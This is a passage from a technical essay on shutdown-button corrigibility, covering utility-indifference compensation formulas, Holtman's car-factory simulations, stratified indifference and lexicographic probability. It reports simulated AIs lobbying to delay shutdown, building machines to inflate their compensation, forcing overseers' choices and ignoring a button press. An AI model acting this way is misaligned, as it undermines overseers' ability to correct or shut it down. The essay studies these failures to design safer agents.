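If only cars mattered, the gamble would be worth taking when the probability of winning is above 0.5. The AI with no compensation needs better odds because losing also makes the button press happen three steps earlier. Each step in the simulation counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. With these settings, winning gives the AI 20 units and losing takes away about 44, so it should start gambling at a probability of about 0.69, which fits the table.

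The 2015 formula calculates the compensation from the moment before the press, assuming that no press follows. Here, that means assuming the gamble paid off, so this AI gambles at any odds. (If a press is certain, the formula is undefined, a problem the next section addresses.) Holtman's formula starts just after the press, when the AI has already lost the gamble. It adds what the AI could have earned from then on under its normal reward and subtracts what it could earn under the new one. This doesn't compensate the AI for the cars it has already lost, so it ignores the arm and considers only the odds.

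This removes the improbability drive, but not every reason to build the arm. At 0.6, the AI still takes a gamble that comes with an arm, so it sometimes causes a press. Holtman's remedy is to ensure that building an arm takes substantial resources and that the AI could take the same gamble without one. In another run, Holtman let the AI press or disable the button, and a small effect on car production in that step was enough to decide whether it did. When doing either cut production by 1%, the AI did neither. When production didn't change, it was indifferent, and when production rose by 1%, it always did one or the other.

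The AI may also be able to influence the compensation itself. Holtman makes the reward function part of the simulated world, which gives the AI a reason to protect it. Holtman thinks the 2015 agent fails to preserve its shutdown behaviour partly because its model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. But a machine could detect a function inside the world. The formula calculates the amount to subtract from the earnings of a hypothetical AI that has only the post-press reward function. The real AI can build a machine that sabotages the factory if it detects such an AI. The machine never activates, because no such AI exists, but the hypothetical AI's earnings fall and the compensation rises. In the simulation, the AI built this machine and lobbied for people to press the button sooner. Holtman's revised formula puts the post-press function outside the world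 for this one calculation, so that no machine can detect it.

### A random event out of the agent's reach

In Armstrong's design of 2010, the compensation depends on a chance event that comes after the button. To fit this into the 2015 model, suppose that the button's signal passes through a device that nearly always transmits it and very rarely blocks it. The agent switches to *s* only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. The compensation then makes this outcome worth as much, on average, as a press whose signal the device blocks. By the same cancellation as before, the agent's first act maximises

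P(not pressed; *a*) · E[*u* | not pressed; *a*] + P(pressed; *a*) · E[*u* | pressed and blocked; *a*].

In the lottery plan, let the prize be worth W and a losing ticket be worth 0. The first term is 10<sup>-7</sup> · W. The second is 0 because the ticket has already lost by then, as in Armstrong's answer to the earlier lottery objection. The plan is therefore worth 10<sup>-7</sup> · W, the same as the ticket without the device.

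The same holds for any plan, as long as the blocking is independent of the press and of whatever the plan depends on. Learning that the device blocked the signal then doesn't change the odds of anything else, so the two terms add up to an ordinary average. This follows from the formula, though it isn't a published theorem. The agent acts on distorted odds only about the chance event itself and its consequences.

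In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong also said that the indifference could break if someone could manipulate the probability of quantum events. Suppose the agent could ensure that the button gets pressed and that the device blocks the signal only if the ticket wins. Every world with a press and a blocked signal would then have a winning ticket, and the plan would be worth W again.

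The agent doesn't need that much control. Suppose, for illustration, that the device blocks one signal in a billion by chance, and the agent can't prevent this but can force a block if its ticket wins. Given a press and a blocked signal, the probability that the ticket won is

10<sup>-7</sup> / (10<sup>-7</sup> + 10<sup>-9</sup>) ≈ 0.99.

If forcing a block works only one time in ten, the figure is still about 0.91. Any probability the agent adds to a very rare event can easily exceed the event's original probability, so rarer events need better protection. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. A relay that fails through wear would be a poor choice, because a capable agent could probably find a way to wear it out.

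Even with perfect protection, the agent still plans for worlds in which somebody pressed the button and nothing happened. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines this using a three-sided die that comes up *a* with a tiny probability ε, *b* with the same probability, and blank otherwise. On *a*, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. On *b*, a mechanism pushes it down. The agent's utility depends on its normal goal if the die shows *a*, depends on its shutdown goal if it shows *b*, and is constant if it is blank. This makes it a rare-event agent whose trigger event is the die landing on *a* or *b*. It has no reason to press the button or guard it, because force on the button has no effect in the worlds it cares about.

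The die imitates an intervention, in which something outside the usual chain of causes sets the button's position. Normally, an agent that has built the lottery device can infer that its ticket won if it learns that nobody pressed the button. But if a mechanism holds the button up regardless of the lottery result, the chance that the ticket won is still one in 10 million. The improbability drive relies on that inference, so it fails under an intervention.

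In the *a* worlds, if people try the button and it doesn't move, they may use bombs instead, which would interfere with the agent's normal goal. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent this in advance, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. People could promise never to use bombs after a failed press, but the post calls that solution brittle and unrealistic.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, review this approach under the name *causal indifference*. They consider it better than the 2015 function because the agent prepares to obey a shutdown instruction and avoids building machines that would ignore one. However, the agent has no incentive to keep its overseer properly informed, so the overseer may not know when to give the instruction.

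### Stratified indifference

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, also starts from the fact that worlds where a press fails are strange, since people in them would try again or panic at having seen something so improbable. It would be better to make the agent indifferent between people choosing one utility function for it and people choosing another, with no failed attempt involved. But then the compensation depends on the choice itself, which the agent can influence, so the lottery trick becomes possible again.

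Armstrong's example has two candidate functions, *u* and *v*. People will choose one of them, with even odds, for the AI to maximise, but the AI could force the choice. It also holds a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can spend the money to raise the function that people have chosen to 1. Otherwise, *u* stays at 0 and *v* at 0.5.

The AI could force people to choose *u* if the ticket wins and *v* if it loses. The value of *u* when people choose it is then 1. Compensation that raises *v* to match gives this manipulation a score of 1. Another form of compensation keeps the original even odds of each choice, which gives a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both scores are higher than the AI could get in any other way.

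Stratified indifference blocks the manipulation by scoring each world according to the function that people *would have* chosen if the AI had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. If ∅ is the default action, the score of an act *a* is

P(*u* chosen | ∅) · E<sub>∅,*u*</sub>[*u* | *a*] + P(*v* chosen | ∅) · E<sub>∅,*v*</sub>[*v* | *a*].

The subscript ∅,*u* means that facts the AI's act doesn't affect, such as the lottery draw, keep the probabilities they would have if the AI took the default action and people chose *u*. The subscript ∅,*v* does the same for *v*. Laid out world by world, the example looks like this:

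| Ticket | Choice if the AI does nothing | Probability | Score for doing nothing | Score for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses | *u* | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses | *v* | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wins | *u* | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Wins | *v* | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

The two plans differ only when the ticket wins and people would have chosen *v*. The manipulation makes them choose *u* instead, so the AI spends its winnings on *u*. But this world is still evaluated by *v*, which stays at 0.5. The AI therefore does better by not manipulating people's choice.

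Armstrong gives the expected utility of *v* when the AI does nothing as 0.525, which is its average over all worlds, including those where people choose *u*. But *v* contributes 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 to the AI's score, the figure a commenter proposed as a correction. Adding 0.05 from *u* gives the 0.325 in the table. The formula in an earlier version of the scheme had a minus sign between the *u* and *v* terms, although the worked example added them. The revised formula has a plus sign.

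The method doesn't penalise an AI merely because people end up less likely to choose *u*. Suppose an act directly raised *u* to 1, left *v* at 0.5, and happened to cut the chance of people choosing *u* to one in ten. Its score would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, well above 0.325, because the act improves *u* whether or not people choose it. In the lottery manipulation, by contrast, *u* is 1 only in the worlds where the AI has forced people to choose it.

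The repair requires a default action that someone can specify and a causal model good enough for the AI to separate what its action affects from what it doesn't. It also requires that there be a fact about what people would have chosen if the AI had taken the default action. Armstrong adds that the agent isn't reflectively stable, meaning it could have reason to change its own utility function, though further compensation might prevent this.

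A commenter, jessicata, found a more serious difficulty. In the shutdown problem, the default probability of a shutdown is close to zero, because people would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing. If some people are impatient enough to shut down even an idle AI, the AI's aim is to find out whether its overseers are that impatient, and to shut down if they are. It treats a real press of the button only as evidence about their patience, so it will sometimes ignore the signal. Armstrong agreed that the scheme works this way. The agent has reason to learn what people would have chosen, but no particular reason to preserve the mechanism through which they choose.

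Nobody in that discussion proposed a way to avoid the objection. Carey and Everitt don't cover stratified indifference in their literature review, and they conclude that no algorithm devised by 2023 gave a system an incentive to accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

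## When the event has probability zero or is rounded to zero

If wear is the only cause of failure and *p* is its probability, the relay agent's levers have expected utilities of 10*p* and 4*p*. Lever A is better for any positive *p*, but the levers tie at *p* = 0.

A designer could instead tell the agent to maximise E[*u* | the relay fails], its average utility given a failure. For any positive *p*, this leads to the same choice. But when *p* is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so the levers' scores are undefined rather than tied.

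Decision theorists call an event with probability zero a *null event*. Easwaran notes that many philosophers think a rational agent should give zero probability only to things it has ruled out completely. An agent that followed this principle would never treat a possible failure as null, but the principle is hard to follow. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses an example of Hájek's in which someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times. Under one prospect, the agent goes to heaven if every toss lands heads, and under the other it goes to hell if every toss lands heads. Under both, nothing happens otherwise. An endless run of heads is possible but has probability zero, so both prospects have the same expected utility.

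Hájek, following Easwaran, holds that expected utility theory doesn't require the agent to be indifferent in such a tie, so the agent can use another principle, such as dominance, which favors an act that is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. The relay agent could use dominance to choose lever A if wear were the only cause of failure, since lever A would then never be worse than lever B. Dominance can't settle the choice if tampering is also possible, because each lever is then better in one kind of failure and dominance provides no way to weigh one kind against the other.

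Kosonen also shows that this use of dominance conflicts with Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y. Let X pay $10 if every toss lands heads, let Y pay $1 in the same case, and let Z be a certain loss of $10. By dominance, X is better than Y. But any gamble between X and Z has a positive chance of losing $10 and only a zero-probability gain to offset it, so it is worse than Y. The next section covers a theory that gives up Continuity to keep such preferences.

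Armstrong's detonator design can also require dividing zero by zero. Its correction uses U(E<sub>0</sub>), the average utility of the worlds where the explosives fail. To calculate this average, the AI divides those worlds' contribution to expected utility by their probability. If the AI works out before the event that the explosives can't fail, both numbers are zero. Armstrong warns that this "may lead to errors, depending on the implementation".

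This is another reason he advises using a quantum measurement, besides its constant probability. Some events look random only because the AI doesn't know enough to predict them, and a more capable AI might be able to. The result of a quantum measurement should stay uncertain until the measurement happens.

The same division can also come up after the event. Armstrong defines the correction using the AI's initial probabilities, so it stays the same whatever happens. If a programmer instead had the AI recalculate it from its current beliefs, the AI would give the explosives' failure a probability of zero once it saw them go off. The calculation would then break down in the case that nearly always occurs.

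### A button press predicted with certainty

Holtman got an undefined value when simulating the 2015 compensation formula in the car factory. At each time step in these runs, the AI can give up a tenth of its production to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Its *lobbying power* is the number of time steps by which one lobbying action shifts the button press.

The first term of the formula is the normal reward the AI expects, given that nobody presses the button in the next step. But the AI predicts its world by running a copy of it, so just before a press, it is certain that the press is coming. The condition then has probability zero, so the term is undefined. Holtman set it to zero in the simulator and described this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

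The simulator prints what the AI does at each step. In these runs, it lobbied as follows:

| Lobbying power | No compensation | 2015 formula, with zero for undefined terms | 2015 formula without its conditions | Holtman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.5 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
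| 1 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Hastens the press | Doesn't lobby |
| 2 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Hastens the press | Doesn't lobby |
| 5 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Hastens the press | Doesn't lobby |

With a lobbying power of 5 and the zero in place, the AI made petrol cars for five steps and lobbied for a delay in the sixth. It then lobbied again every five steps, and nobody ever pressed the button.

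The zero removes the amount that the formula adds for lost earnings and leaves only the subtraction, so the AI loses more from the press than it would with no compensation. Holtman doesn't give figures for this, but they follow from the paper's settings. If the press comes after step 6 of 25, the remaining steps are worth about 86 units to an AI with no compensation, about 173 to one with Holtman's compensation, and about 29 to one with the zero. This fits the runs with a lobbying power of 0.2, in which the AI with no compensation lobbied once and the AI with the zero lobbied several times.

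Holtman says no other constant would have worked. The amount the AI should receive depends on how much production the press cuts off. By the same calculation, the remaining steps should be worth 173 units for a press after step 6, 149 after step 12 and 82 after step 20. A constant that was right for one of these times would be wrong for the others, which could give the AI a reason to change when the press happens.

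Another of Holtman's runs shows that the balance has to be exact. The AI had no compensation in this run, and Holtman varied its reward for each electric car after the press. At a reward of 1.5, the AI lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. It didn't lobby at exactly 2, which was its reward for each petrol car before the press.

Holtman also tried removing both conditions from the 2015 formula. This avoids the division by zero, but the calculation still starts one step before the press, so it includes the cars made in that step. If the AI made nine petrol cars while lobbying, they count as 2 each under the normal reward and −2 each under the new one, and the difference gives the AI a bonus of 36. Earlier rewards count for more, so an AI with enough lobbying power tries to bring the press forward. Holtman's own formula starts just after the press and uses no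 condition, so it has neither problem.

### How a positive probability becomes zero

Few agents outside a simulator can predict a button press with certainty. More often, an agent will assign the trigger event probability zero because it has learned that the event didn't happen. If a test light proves to the relay agent that the relay works, neither lever matters to it any more. Because trigger events are so improbable, an agent that can find out whether one happened will nearly always learn that it didn't. The miracle design avoids the problem because no observation can rule out a miracle, and a counterfactual Oracle avoids it by answering before it could learn whether the system will erase its answer.

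Computer arithmetic can also turn a small probability into zero, which programmers call *underflow*. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about 6 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, so a one-in-a-billion relay failure becomes zero. The 32-bit format goes down to about 10<sup>-45</sup>, but some processors save time by replacing anything below about 10<sup>-38</sup> with zero. After the ON code arrives, the miracle agent's probability is 8 × 10<sup>-40</sup>, which those processors would replace with zero. The 64-bit format goes down to about 5 × 10<sup>-324</sup>, which is enough for a code of 100 binary digits but not for one of 1,100.

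Rounding can cause a tie even when the format can store the probability, because a 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 16 significant digits. If ordinary worlds are worth a billion, adding 10<sup>-8</sup> for lever A or 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> for lever B doesn't change the stored total, so the levers tie. In 32-bit arithmetic, they tie even if ordinary worlds are worth only 1.

These examples are worked out from the number formats rather than observed in real agents. The closest evidence comes from the first version of Holtman's simulator, where rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs. Designers can avoid most such errors by setting the constant to zero and storing the logarithms of probabilities, or by having the agent compare the levers' values given a failure. They still have to estimate those values, and a later section covers the difficulty of sampling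 events this rare.

### Rules that ignore small probabilities

An agent might also deliberately treat the trigger event as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the eighteenth century. Kosonen reports that Monton thinks rationality requires this, while Smith thinks rationality only permits it. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes a cutoff below which AI agents would ignore probabilities, to stop people from exploiting them with offers like the mugger's.

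Kosonen lists several suggested thresholds. Buffon chose one in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which sensible people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and Monton about one in 2 quadrillion. Applied to the examples here, they give these results:

| Trigger event | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check on one attendee in a hundred | 10<sup>-2</sup> | Counts | Counts | Counts |
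| The relay's failure | 10<sup>-9</sup> | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| A miracle, after ON arrives | 8 × 10<sup>-40</sup> | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

In the simplest version of the rule, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, the agent assumes that outcomes with probabilities below the threshold won't happen and then maximises expected utility. Kosonen objects that this rule counts a tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than a certainty of nothing. A rare-event agent whose trigger event is below the threshold faces a choice like this every time, so the rule makes it indifferent between all its options.

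The levers can tie even when the trigger event as a whole is above the threshold. Suppose the relay fails with probability 8 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, just above Condorcet's threshold of about 6.9 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, and half of all failures are due to tampering. Lever B is then the better choice, with two good outcomes to lever A's one, but each of these three outcomes has a probability of only 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. If the rule applies to each outcome separately, it ignores all three and the levers tie.

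The design in *Anti-Pascaline agent* limits utilities instead. For each policy, it cuts off the highest and lowest utilities that have a total probability of at most ε. In one example, the agent can pay ε² for a coupon that pays 1 unit with probability 0.75ε. If ε is one in a million, the coupon is worth 750,000 times its price on average, but the agent refuses it because the possible win is cut off and the price, included only to break ties, decides against buying. If the agent knows that it will get the offer twice, it buys both coupons, because its chance of winning something is then about 1.5ε, which is above the cutoff.

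The main reason to adopt such a rule is to avoid what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, which means giving up a sure gain, however large, for a tiny chance of something vastly better. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the ticket's chance of working. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person almost certainly dies. If the person ignored chances below some threshold, the trades would stop being worthwhile long before then.

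But small risks add up. A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* imagines a self-driving car that ignores any risk below one in 10,000. The car could overtake dangerously every day and would have a terrible accident after about 10,000 such manoeuvres. The philosopher Pruss (2022) considers this build-up of risk over the long run the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, though he thinks a rule for trimming extreme utilities could answer it. The problem also arises when many agents each make one choice. In an example from Kosonen, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid hits, though together the systems would almost certainly have stopped it.

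Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate similar choices together, as the Anti-Pascaline agent does with its two coupons. Kosonen points out a problem with extending this to other people's choices, which is that what one operator should do then depends on how many others there are, even distant ones the operator can't affect. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like those it was meant to prevent or to cyclic preferences.

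The rule may have merits for people, but it is of little use to a rare-event agent. Such an agent has nothing to lose in ordinary worlds, so it can't be reckless in the way the dying person is, but the rule's drawback remains. Among a billion relay agents, about one on average will have a relay that fails. If they all treat failure as impossible, that agent will choose a lever without regard to which one is better.

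Kosonen's Lexical Discounting and the tail discounting described by Beckstead and Thomas do less harm than some other versions of the rule because they use the ignored outcomes to break ties. If an agent's utility is exactly constant across ordinary worlds, its options always tie on the remaining outcomes, so the ignored outcomes decide every choice and the relay agent goes back to lever A. But any leakage of utility into ordinary worlds would override the ignored outcomes.

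### What a degenerate agent does

Holtman's formal model has the agent pick one of the best acts "in a way that is left undefined" when several are tied. For most agents, this gap seldom matters. For a degenerate agent, whatever fills it makes every decision. The usual ways of settling a tie compare like this, where an agent that always falls back on a default counts as paralysed:

| What settles the tie | What the relay agent does | Paralysed? |
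|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the program stops with an error | Pulls neither lever | Yes |
| A default of doing nothing | Pulls neither lever | Yes |
| The order of a fixed list | Always pulls the first lever listed | Yes, since the first act serves as a default |
| A random draw | Pulls each lever half the time | No |
| The effort each act takes | Does whatever is easiest | Only if the same act is always easiest |
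| A side payment | Pulls whichever lever someone pays for | No |

A random draw keeps the agent active, but if the relay has failed, the agent gets 7 on average instead of the 10 it would get from lever A. A side payment also keeps it active, but leaves the decision to whoever pays, even if the payment is only ε², the coupon's price. A later section covers how other people can exploit the agent with such payments.

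An agent that maximises a conditional expectation may get stuck on an act that nobody chose as the default. When the event's probability is zero or is rounded to zero, calculating the expectation can mean dividing zero by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number") in standard computer arithmetic. Any test of whether one number is greater than another is false if either is NaN. Suppose a program starts with the first act on its list and switches only when it finds one with a higher score. If every score is NaN, it never switches, so it appears to prefer the first act.

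Paralysis can be the safest of these outcomes. When all acts tie, an agent that breaks ties at random will sometimes choose a disastrous one. An agent that always defaults to doing nothing won't, and a designer who expects ties can choose the default in advance. But doing nothing can also be harmful, so an agent in charge of an unstable reactor needs a default that keeps the reactor under control.

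An agent that can foresee a later tie may have a reason to prevent it. Holtman's simulator assumes that the AI's later self will break ties in whatever way is worst for the AI's present goal. In one run, the AI could change the reward that its later self would get for each electric car before the button press. It was indifferent to raising this reward from 1 to 1.5, because the later self would still make petrol cars, which earn 2. But it refused to raise the reward to 2, because then the later self might make either kind. An agent with flat utility has no such reason to prepare for the tie it would face on learning that its relay works, because that tie arises only in worlds where its actions don't affect its utility.

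## Ranking improbable events with lexicographic probability

If wear and tampering both have probability zero, the relay agent can't use expected utility or dominance to choose between its levers. It needs a way to give one event of probability zero more weight than another. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) do this by giving the agent a list of probability distributions in order of importance, which they call a *lexicographic probability system* (LPS). The name refers to dictionary order, in which a later letter matters only if all the earlier letters are the same.

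Their example is a die that can land on a face, an edge or a corner. The top level of the list gives each of the 6 faces a probability of 1/6. The next level gives each of the 12 edges 1/12, and the last gives each of the 8 corners 1/8. An edge has probability zero at the top level, but the agent still treats it as possible, though infinitely less likely than a face.

To compare two acts, the agent works out their expected utilities at the top level and picks the act with the higher one. Only if they tie does it move down a level and compare them again. This rule is *lexicographic expected utility*. With levels p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>K</sub>, each act gets a list of scores,

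(E<sub>1</sub>[*u*], E<sub>2</sub>[*u*], …, E<sub>K</sub>[*u*]),

where E<sub>k</sub> is the average under p<sub>k</sub>. The agent prefers the act with the higher score at the first place where the two lists differ.

Suppose one bet pays *v* dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays 1 dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. At the top level, the bets are worth *v*/6 and 1/6. The agent takes the first bet if *v* is above 1 and the second if *v* is below 1. If *v* is exactly 1, the bets tie at the top level, and the agent takes the second because it also pays on an edge, so no value of *v* makes the agent indifferent.

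### The axiom that has to go

Ordinary expected utility theory can't produce this pattern, because it includes Continuity, the axiom that conflicted with breaking ties by dominance in Kosonen's example. Blume and colleagues call it the Archimedean axiom.

Blume and colleagues keep the axioms that the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive and that mixing two acts with the same third act doesn't change which is better. They weaken Continuity so that it applies only to acts that differ in a single state. For example, it still applies to three acts that differ only in their payoff if wear breaks the relay, but it no longer requires the agent to trade a gain in that state against a loss when the relay works.

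Their representation theorem shows that, when the number of possible states is finite, an agent satisfies the remaining axioms exactly when a utility function and a lexicographic probability system (LPS) describe its preferences. The LPS never needs more levels than there are states. Under a stronger axiom, which requires the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state, each state has positive probability at some level. The agent then never chooses an act that another act dominates.

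The proof builds on an older theorem by Hausner, which replaces each single utility number with a list of numbers when Continuity fails. Blume and colleagues turn Hausner's list into one utility function and several probability distributions. (A designer could instead rank several goals, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025). That is a different idea, which a later section covers.)

The agent's preferences completely determine the top level but only partly determine the lower ones. Suppose the levels are a working relay, then wear, then tampering. Replacing the last level with an even mixture of wear and tampering wouldn't change any choice, because the agent consults that level only when two acts have tied on wear. Using the same mixture in place of the second level would change many choices, because the agent would then weigh tampering alongside wear.

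### Ranking the relay's failures

With the same payoffs for wear and tampering as before (10 and 0 for lever A, 4 and 20 for lever B), the levers score as follows under three arrangements of the levels:

| Levels, from the top | Lever A | Lever B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works; wear; tampering | (0, 10, 0) | (0, 4, 20) | A |
| Works; tampering; wear | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 20, 4) | B |
| Works; wear and tampering at equal odds | (0, 5) | (0, 12) | B |

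In the first row, the agent decides before it considers tampering, so lever B's payoff of 20 has no effect, and even a payoff of a billion wouldn't help B. In the last row, wear and tampering are on the same level, so the agent weighs them by their probabilities. If *q* is the share of failures due to tampering, lever A is worth 10(1 − *q*) and lever B is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 20*q*. The agent switches from A to B when *q* passes 3/13, or about 23%.

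The same reasoning applies to any rare-event agent. Suppose its utility is a constant *c* in ordinary worlds, and level *k* is the first at which the trigger event X has positive probability. At every level above *k*, all acts score *c* and tie. At level *k*, the constant again makes no difference, so the agent picks the act with the highest average utility given X, and looks further down only if several acts tie. Armstrong and O'Rourke's effective disbelief required the event to have positive probability, and an LPS extends it to events with probability zero at the top level. This follows from the definitions, but Blume and colleagues don't discuss agents of this kind.

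When the agent learns that an event has occurred, it updates by discarding the levels that gave the event probability zero and applying the usual formula for conditional probability to the rest. If the relay agent learns that the relay has failed, it discards the level on which the relay works. The best lever according to the remaining levels is the one the agent would have pulled anyway.

### Leakage with no safe amount

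With an ordinary failure probability of one in a billion, the agent would still choose lever A despite a leakage of almost 6 × 10<sup>-9</sup> in B's favour. If the relay's failure is on a lower level, any leakage in B's favour makes the agent choose B. For example, if lever B saves 10<sup>-100</sup> units of effort when the relay works, B wins at the top level and the agent never considers a failure. Making the payoffs on failure a trillion times larger wouldn't change the result.

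So an LPS is a poor substitute for a small probability that the agent knows. Suppose the leakage is 10<sup>-12</sup> and failures have probability 10<sup>-9</sup>. An agent that uses the real probability still pulls lever A, while one that moves failures to a lower level of the LPS pulls lever B. The LPS helps only when the agent would otherwise assign the event probability zero.

Computer arithmetic can create leakage even where the design has none. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 exceeds 0.3 by about 6 × 10<sup>-17</sup>. If a program stores the constant for ordinary worlds as 0.3 for lever A but computes it as 0.1 + 0.2 for lever B, the agent pulls B because the LPS gives this rounding error absolute priority. The rounding described in the previous section had the opposite effect, turning a real difference into a tie.

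A programmer might tell the agent to ignore top-level differences smaller than some tolerance, but this can make its preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and there are three acts:

| Act | Ordinary worlds | Trigger event |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 12 |
| G | 0.0006 | 6 |
| H | 0.0012 | 0 |

F and G differ by no more than the tolerance in ordinary worlds, so the agent compares them on the trigger event, and F beats G. G beats H in the same way. But H exceeds F by 0.0012 in ordinary worlds, which is more than the tolerance, so H beats F. The agent therefore has no best act, and if its rule is to pick an act that no other act beats, it cannot choose. Fixing the utility of ordinary worlds in the code, as in the counterfactual Oracle's reward, is safer than having the agent estimate it.

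Any influence over the trigger event also counts as leakage. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, acts can't change which state occurs, so the trigger event is unriggable by assumption. If the relay agent had even a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of breaking the relay itself, trying to break it and then pulling lever A would be worth 10<sup>-29</sup> at the top level. The agent would try, because leaving the relay alone is worth 0 at that level.

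Armstrong's compensation avoids most of this fragility. Even if the worlds where the explosives fail have probability zero at the top level, an LPS can supply the average utility his correction needs from the first level that gives them positive probability. The correction then copies that average into the likely worlds, so the full difference between acts appears at the top level. For the relay, the levers would score 10 and 4 there, and a small leakage couldn't reverse the choice. This is an inference from combining the two formulas, not a published design.

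Even without leakage, a choice can depend on an exact tie. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example with three outcomes, each with a probability of about one third. The agent bets on the second outcome if the first is less likely by any ordinary amount, however small. If that gap is exactly zero, a lower level that slightly favours the first outcome decides the choice, and the agent bets on the first instead. No measurement could tell the agent whether the gap was zero or just very small, so in such a case the LPS makes the agent's choices erratic.

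### Starting from conditional probability

Another approach doesn't rank distributions at all. It treats conditional probability as basic and gives a distribution for every condition, including conditions of probability zero. Halpern credits Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti with the first formal versions, in the 1930s. Alfréd Rényi supplied most of the axioms in the 1950s, and Roger Myerson brought the idea into game theory in 1986 under the name *conditional probability system*. It has to satisfy

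P(E | E) = 1, and P(G | E) = P(G | F) · P(F | E)

whenever G is part of F and F is part of E. The second rule is the ordinary multiplication rule, with no requirement that any of the events have positive probability.

For the relay, such a system could assign probability 1 to the relay working, to wear being the cause if it fails, and to tampering being the cause if it fails and wear is ruled out. An LPS with the levels in the order works, wear, tampering gives the same conditional beliefs. But an agent with such a system and an agent with an LPS behave differently before they learn anything.

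Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, use a coin that could land on its edge to show how a conditional probability system differs from a lexicographic probability system (LPS). One act pays a dollar for heads or tails. A second act pays the same, plus a prize if the coin lands on its edge. An agent with an LPS prefers the second act from the start, while an agent with a conditional probability system is indifferent until it learns that the coin has landed on its edge, and then prefers the second.

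A rare-event agent usually has to act before it knows whether the trigger event X has occurred. If it has a conditional probability system and maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, all its acts tie. A designer can avoid this by making it maximise E[*u* | X] directly. The conditional probability system defines this value even though the ratio formula gives zero divided by zero, and leakage in ordinary worlds no longer matters because the agent ignores those worlds. However, an agent that can influence X may try to make X occur mainly when *u* is likely to be high, as the 2015 shutdown agent did with its button.

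An LPS can leave an agent indifferent between distinct acts, although Dominiak and colleagues write that it rules this out. Levers A and B have different payoffs, but if 3 in every 13 failures are due to tampering and all failures are on one level, both levers score 0 at the top level and 100/13 at the level below, so they tie on every level.

### Infinitesimals, and where the approaches part

A third approach keeps a single probability distribution but allows it to use *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If ε is an infinitesimal, wear can have probability ε, tampering ε² and a working relay 1 − ε − ε². Lever A is then worth 10ε and lever B 4ε + 20ε². A's value exceeds B's by ε(6 − 20ε), which is positive, so the agent pulls A, as it does when an LPS ranks wear above tampering.

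The same calculation works with ordinary probabilities. If wear has probability *p* and tampering has probability *p*², lever A is better for any *p* below 0.3. The LPS therefore gives the right answer even when the probabilities are well above zero, provided the probability of tampering falls as the square of the probability of wear.

Halpern proves that when the number of states is finite, every LPS corresponds to a distribution with infinitesimals that leads to the same choices, and vice versa. He also proves that conditional probability systems correspond only to LPSs in which no state has positive probability on more than one level.

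Overlapping levels can express a preference that no conditional probability system can. Suppose wear and tampering have equal odds on the second level, and a third level contains only wear. The agent prefers 1 unit if the relay fails through wear to 1 unit if it fails through tampering, but prefers 1.001 units for tampering to 1 for wear. A conditional probability system would have to give wear either exactly half the probability, making the agent indifferent between the first two options, or more than half by some fixed amount, reversing the second preference if the payoffs are close enough.

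Which infinitesimal ε is doesn't affect the agent's choices, but it can affect whether events are independent. If two relays each fail with probability ε and their failures are independent, both fail with probability ε². Halpern shows that changing this joint probability to ε³, while keeping each relay's own probability at ε, makes the failures dependent without changing any of the agent's choices. A designer who wants the agent to treat two trigger events as independent therefore can't check this by observing its choices among bets on those events.

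The approaches differ in what they can represent when there are infinitely many states. Halpern credits Robert Stalnaker with an example that can be adapted to a relay that might fail on any one of infinitely many days, all equally likely. Given that it fails on one of ten particular days, each of those days has probability one tenth. A conditional probability system can represent this, and so can infinitesimals, by giving each day probability ε. An LPS can't, because some level would have to give every day the same positive probability, and the probabilities of enough days would add up to more than 1.

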